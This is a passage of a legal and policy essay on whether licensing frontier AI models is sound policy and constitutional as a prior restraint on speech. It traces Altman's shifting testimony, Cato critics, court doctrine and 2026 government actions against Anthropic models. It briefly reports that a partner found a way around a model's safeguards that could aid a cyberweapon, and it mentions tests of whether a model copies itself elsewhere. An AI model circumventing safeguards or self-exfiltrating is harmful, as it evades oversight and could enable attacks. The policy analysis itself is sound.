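Her position on antitrust also weakens her warning about acquisitions. If licensing did push start-ups to sell themselves to Microsoft or Google, antitrust enforcers would be the officials best placed to block the sales. Start-ups already have reasons to sell, since a larger company can give them computing power and customers. A licensing requirement would add to those reasons mainly for a company about to cross the threshold.

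### Altman's answer in 2025

Altman returned to the Senate on May 8, 2025, to testify before the Commerce Committee. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas asked how harmful it would be for the United States to follow Europe and create a "heavy-handed prior approval" process for AI. Altman said it would be "disastrous", according to Tech Policy Press' *Sam Altman Testifies at US Senate Hearing on AI Competitiveness*. Smith, who also testified, agreed and warned that "pre-approval requirements" would slow innovation. Both men had proposed such a requirement for frontier models in 2023.

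Cruz had asked a leading question, and Altman did not reject all regulation. When Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no. He thought some policy was good, but had become more afraid it could go too far. Still, a license for frontier models is a form of prior approval, and he made no exception for it.

Peter Wildeford, an AI policy analyst quoted in thezvi's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, guessed that Altman was representing his business and trying to "fit in with the vibes". That is plausible, because Altman had meant licensing for more advanced systems than those of 2023, so by his own reasoning a license should have become more urgent as models improved. But by 2025 the administration and the mood in Congress had changed. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, described the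 senators as largely friendly and the hearing as focused on beating China.

The reversal makes it harder to believe the 2023 proposal was sincere, but it doesn't show that OpenAI wanted protection from competitors. A company that expected a license to shut out its rivals would have had a reason to keep asking for one. Perhaps OpenAI decided that the delays would hurt it more than the protection would help, or perhaps Altman really did change his mind. A license would have the same effect on a start-up whatever OpenAI's motive was, so the motive is a poor guide to whether Congress should adopt one.

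### Regulation without licenses

Some critics share Huddleston's objection to licensing but want much more regulation than she does. Wheeler called Altman's plan "two-thirds of the right idea". He wanted enforceable standards and a new agency, but thought both should cover all AI providers, not just a few licensed ones. He pointed out that people can modify free, open-source models on a laptop, and compared these models to the pirate radio stations that the FCC hunts down. A license for the largest models would do nothing about these open-source models.

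Guha and colleagues are more cautious about new institutions. They advise against a single AI super-agency and favor reporting of harmful incidents and government oversight of outside auditors. The Center for Data Innovation's *There Is No Master Regulator for All Human Decision Making* (2023) likewise rejects a single regulator but supports a national privacy law, algorithmic accountability bills and more technical expertise in existing agencies.

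Congress could also license companies by size. A 2023 bill from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham would have required licenses only for dominant platforms, defined by their users and sales. This would spare start-ups almost completely. But as Guha and colleagues note, a company can release a transformative model without a large market share, and the bill would not have covered OpenAI before ChatGPT. A license that does more to protect small competitors is also more likely to leave a dangerous model from one of them uncovered.

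Wheeler's favorite example of a good standard is the Tickle Me Elmo doll, which gave off a weak radio signal and so had to meet FCC criteria. This requirement is closer to licensing than he suggests, because a manufacturer must show that such a device complies before selling it.

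## Is a model license a prior restraint on speech?

A prior restraint is a government bar on expression before publication, and American courts presume that such bars are unconstitutional. If releasing an AI model counts as expression, a law that makes the developer wait for a license closely resembles a prior restraint. This objection could be more powerful than the economic ones because courts could strike down a licensing statute on this ground.

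### What the Cato scholars said about speech

Between 2023 and 2025, the Cato scholars came close to arguing that a model license is a prior restraint on speech, but did not quite do so. Jennifer Huddleston mostly objected to requiring permission because it slows innovation. Her *Statement of Jennifer Huddleston* (2023), written for a Senate forum on AI and elections, raises the First Amendment. She warned that rules on the use of AI in political material might silence or compel some speech, but she was discussing warning labels on election ads, not licenses for models.

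David Inserra, Cato's fellow for free expression and technology, described two dangers in a July 2024 briefing paper, *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Threatens Free Expression*. Regulation could keep new developers out of the market, leaving people with models whose makers share a narrow idea of acceptable speech. Governments could also push developers to suppress what officials consider misinformation or hate speech. Inserra criticized the Blumenthal-Hawley framework, including its licensing regime, for putting government control ahead of innovation. He was cautious about the Constitution, writing only that explicit viewpoint rules "could raise constitutional issues."

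The first of these dangers is Huddleston's point about incumbents, except that the harm is fewer viewpoints rather than less competition. A high compute threshold would weaken both arguments in the same way.

In March 2025, Mittelsteadt advised the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy that the administration should not try to enforce Vice President Vance's promise that American AI would be free of ideological bias (*Comments of Matt Mittelsteadt in response to Request for Information*). He argued that developers can't remove all bias from a probabilistic system and that checking every model's politics would slow them down. He thought OpenAI had been able to answer Google's Deep Research tool with its own in six weeks only because neither company had to worry about ideological compliance. He wanted the government to oppose government-imposed bias and let customers choose among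 models. Four months later, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality.

Mittelsteadt's comments don't discuss licensing, and none of these three documents uses the phrase "prior restraint." An article posted by Encode, an AI policy group, applies the doctrine to a pre-approval regime, but only if models have "some elements of speech." A June 2026 Cato Institute analysis states without that condition that "AI tools are speech," arguing that they reflect their developers' choices and help users express themselves.

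### What courts require of a license

The leading case is *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). Minnesota had shut down a Minneapolis newspaper under a law against "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" publications. The Supreme Court held that the state could punish libel afterwards but could not silence the paper in advance. The Court allowed for exceptions in extreme cases, such as a newspaper revealing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime.

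The government has little room to justify a prior restraint. In 1971 the Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government had to show that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. In 1979 a federal trial judge stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an explanation of how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after another paper published similar information. The judge's order is probably the most useful precedent for anyone who fears that a model will teach people to build weapons, but it is a weak one because it came from a single trial judge in an abandoned case.

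Courts treat licensing somewhat differently, because a license requirement delays expression without necessarily forbidding it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a theater owner showed a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. The Supreme Court held that states could license films if they met three conditions. The censor must grant the license or go to court within a short, specified period. The censor must also prove that the film is unprotected, and the court must decide promptly.

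In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), the Supreme Court added a limit on officials' discretion over permits. An Ohio city let its mayor decide which newspapers could put their racks on public property, on any terms the mayor considered "necessary and reasonable." The Court objected that an official with that much discretion could punish a newspaper for its views while giving another reason. It also let the newspaper challenge the law without first applying for a permit.

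In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court upheld Chicago's permit requirement for large events in city parks even though it lacked the *Freedman* procedures. Chicago didn't need them because its permit decisions didn't depend on what anyone planned to say, but it still needed standards clear enough for a court to review.

### Papers, code, weights and outputs

Which of these rules would apply to AI depends on what the license restrains. A law that made scientists get permission before publishing a new training method would be a prior restraint in the most traditional sense. The 2023 proposals would instead have required licenses for models, companies or data centers.

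Whether code counts as speech is a harder question. In the 1990s the US government treated encryption software as a potential weapon, and Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, needed a license to post his encryption program online. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for him in 1999. It held that programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other, and that the export licensing scheme lacked the *Freedman* safeguards. This is the closest any court has come to deciding whether AI licensing is a prior restraint, and it favors opponents of licensing. But the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before the rehearing.

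Other courts have given code less protection. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit agreed that source code is expressive but said that judges should also consider what it can do. The next year, the Second Circuit upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted the program's function.

A model's weights seem more functional than expressive, because nobody reads billions of numbers to learn what their author thinks. A Lawfare essay argues on this ground that the encryption cases don't protect weights.

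The essay is right that weights are instructions to a machine, but the First Amendment may still protect their distribution. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, even though neither expresses anything. If a model's output is protected speech, a rule against distributing the weights might be unconstitutional for a similar reason.

Whether a license is a prior restraint on speech depends largely on the model's outputs, and scholars disagree about whose speech they could be. Salib (2024) argues that they are not protected speech at all, and describes alternative views. Toni Massaro and Helen Norton think existing law does not rule out rights for a sufficiently complex AI, while Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo treat outputs as the programmers' speech. A third approach relies on the reader's rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965),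 the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda in the mail, although the foreign governments that wrote it had no First Amendment rights. This approach seems the most promising for opponents of licensing, because they would not have to show that a chatbot means anything by what it writes.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida case, tested some of these ideas in 2025. A mother sued the company after her teenage son died by suicide following conversations with one of its chatbots. The judge refused to dismiss the suit on First Amendment grounds, saying she was not prepared at that stage to treat "words strung together" by a language model as speech. She did allow the company to assert its users' right to receive speech. The case later settled, according to TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026). Licensing advocates can cite the ruling,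 but it is weak support because it is a preliminary decision from one trial court that no appeals court has reviewed.

*Garcia* also shows a difficulty for Cato. The mother was using existing law to seek compensation for a specific harm, which is the light-touch approach Huddleston prefers for AI. If courts decide that outputs are fully protected speech, that could weaken licensing, but it would also make lawsuits like this one harder to win.

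### Could a careful license survive?

The most detailed reply is Mark's *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a paper supervised by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Mark expects courts to protect the outputs of language models to some degree, as human speech that a tool has amplified. He calls licensing a "textbook" form of administrative prior restraint, but he thinks courts could uphold it if the law had clear standards, quick decisions and judicial review, and if the government had to justify each refusal.

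The argument then depends on what the safety tests measure. A court might treat a test of whether a model copies itself onto another computer like Chicago's park permits, because it concerns conduct. But a test of whether the model will give instructions for a biological weapon concerns the content of text. That could trigger strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional standard, which requires a law to serve a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than it needs to. Mark thinks a license could survive even strict scrutiny. He relies on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving terrorist groups support, including training in peaceful methods, without proof that an attack was imminent.

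That comparison is weaker than he suggests. The law in *Holder* covered work coordinated with named foreign terrorist groups and left people free to speak independently. It also punished people afterwards rather than requiring permission first. A frontier model serves millions of people, nearly all of whom have no connection to terrorism. A license limited to a few catastrophic capabilities would have a much better chance of being upheld than one that also tested for misinformation or bias.

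The paper is more confident than the institute's web page presenting it. Both include an abstract that concludes that governing AI "requires careful implementation" to avoid legal challenges. But the paper ends by calling licensing and the classification of AI research "legally robust methods for preventing catastrophe," while the web page describes the work as "a starting point," done outside the institute team's expertise.

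The cautious wording fits the evidence better. The Supreme Court has not decided whether a model's output is speech, and Mark himself finds no clear precedent for restraining publication because of a speculative risk, even an existential one. If there is none, classifying research would probably not survive a legal challenge.

### The safeguards and the 2023 framework

The Blumenthal-Hawley framework is a useful test because it is a real proposal centered on licensing. It leaves whoever writes the bill to decide most of what happens when the oversight body refuses a company's license application or is slow to answer it.

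| What the cases require | What the framework provides | What a bill would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Standards that limit discretion | Four programs a company must maintain, with no measure of whether they are good enough | Published criteria and a closed list of grounds for refusal |
| A short deadline | None | A number of days, and a rule for when the body misses it |
| A prompt decision by a court | None | Fast judicial review |
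| A burden of proof on the government | None | A duty to justify each refusal with evidence |

These gaps don't show that the eventual law would have been unconstitutional, since an outline can't contain everything. General administrative law would fill some of them, because a company can usually sue a federal agency over a refusal or an unreasonable delay. But such a suit can easily outlast a model's commercial life. Congress could solve the delay problem by making the license automatic once a deadline passes.

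The burden of proof is harder to fix, because licensing advocates want the developer to show a model is safe, but *Freedman* puts the burden on the censor. Applying *Freedman* in full would remove the feature many supporters of licensing care about most.

Courts might not apply the full prior-restraint test to model licenses. In *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), a case about licenses for adult businesses, three justices would have kept the deadline and the court review but would not have required the city to go to court and carry the burden of proof. They reasoned that the city was judging a business's general qualifications, not the content of each film, and that a business with a lot at stake would be willing to sue.

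An AI company with a model that cost $139 million to train would have a lot at stake. The framework's conditions also look more like the Dallas license because they concern how a company operates, while Altman's proposal to test each model before release looks more like film censorship. So the framework, despite its gaps, may be easier to defend under the First Amendment than Altman's earlier, more precise plan.

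### Vetting without a statute in 2026

In early May 2026, the *New York Times* reported that President Trump was considering a government veto over the release of new models. The Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026) urged him to drop the idea, comparing it to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines.

The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) uses an example closer to speech, the mandatory review of books by former national security officials, which has led to years of disputes over delays and cuts. The comparison is a fair warning about delay. But courts allow these reviews largely because the officials signed agreements and saw secret information, and an AI developer does neither merely by training a model.

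The White House retreated, at least on paper. Trump had planned to sign an executive order on May 21 but postponed it that day. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," he told reporters (Görgen 2026, *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*). The order he issued in early June set up voluntary testing for frontier models and disclaimed any licensing or vetting before release.

On June 12, an export control directive led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that the Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models within hours.

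The government did not publish the letter, its reasons or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) judged that the most likely basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it now needs an export license. Officials had often used such letters to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called it unprecedented to apply export law to the mere use of a model.

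According to Rozenshtein, former White House AI czar David Sacks, giving the government's side, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help make a cyberweapon work. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls when it refused. Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow and had exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other companies' models could also find.

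If Sacks was right, the government had a serious reason to act quickly and some reason not to publish the details. *Freedman* allows a brief restraint while a court considers the matter, but no court was considering this one. The department lifted the restrictions on June 30, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), so they lasted 18 days. In 1971 the Supreme Court gave customs officials 14 days to go to court after seizing imports they considered obscene. The export control statute exempts decisions made under it from the usual judicial review, though a company can still bring a constitutional claim.

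The government could reasonably have answered such a claim by arguing that it was restricting a hacking tool, not anybody's opinions. The Second Circuit accepted much the same argument about the DVD program.

The problem of discretion is harder to answer. In February, Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to loosen contract terms that barred their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on rival models with comparable hacking abilities. This doesn't prove that the June directive was retaliation, but without a published standard, nobody outside the government could tell whether it was. The Court had the same worry about the mayor's discretion in *Lakewood*.

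### "A licensing system in disguise"

Juan Londoño (2026), a technology policy analyst at Cato, argued in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse* that these events had produced "a licensing system in disguise" that was in some ways worse than a formal one. He still considers an agency like the Food and Drug Administration a bad way to govern AI, but such an agency would have to explain its decisions publicly and hear appeals, and Congress would have defined its powers. Anthropic instead got its models back through private talks, and OpenAI reportedly delayed GPT-5.6 because the White House asked it to.

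The Commerce Department had required Anthropic to obtain government approval before foreign nationals could use two of its models. That requirement is a license in the ordinary sense, though it was imposed after release and on a single developer.

Londoño's claim that companies must submit to voluntary tests or face retaliation has less support. He himself reports that Anthropic said it had worked with officials to test the model and had been assured that the model was safe. The episode suggests instead that cooperating with the tests offered no protection, which is perhaps more worrying for developers.

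In May, Londoño urged the administration to keep its light-touch approach and avoid rigid rules. By July he wanted Congress to establish a "statutorily bound regime," limited to significant risks and subject to constitutional checks. Frazier (2026), in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, had also argued on Cato's website that the case for a law from Congress had grown stronger. Neither asked for a licensing agency. Cato's earlier argument had treated the absence of a licensing statute as a protection for developers, but in June that absence left Anthropic with fewer procedural rights than a film distributor had in 1965.

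Some supporters of government vetting were just as critical. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Trump Admin Blocks Anthropic's Latest AI Model* argued that officials must be able to block a model in extraordinary situations, but only under clear rules that apply to every company.

### Making the government go to court

According to Rozenshtein, days before the directive, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that asked for the government to have the power to block models that present unacceptable risks, along with protection against political favoritism. A law could combine the two by letting officials block a model only if they persuaded a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

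Unlike an ordinary license, such a law would let the developer release its model unless the government acted. The government would have to go to court and bear the burden of proof, the two *Freedman* safeguards most at odds with ordinary licensing.

The law would still raise a First Amendment problem, because a court order against publication is also a prior restraint, as the Pentagon Papers case shows. But its standard of imminent catastrophic risk is close to Justice Stewart's test in that case of direct, immediate and irreparable damage, so an order that met the law's standard might well pass Stewart's test too.

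The drawback is that a judge can order a company to switch off a model on its own servers, but an order comes too late once a developer has released the weights publicly. The law would also do little about dangers that only testing before release would reveal, because officials can't prove a risk is imminent until they have found it.
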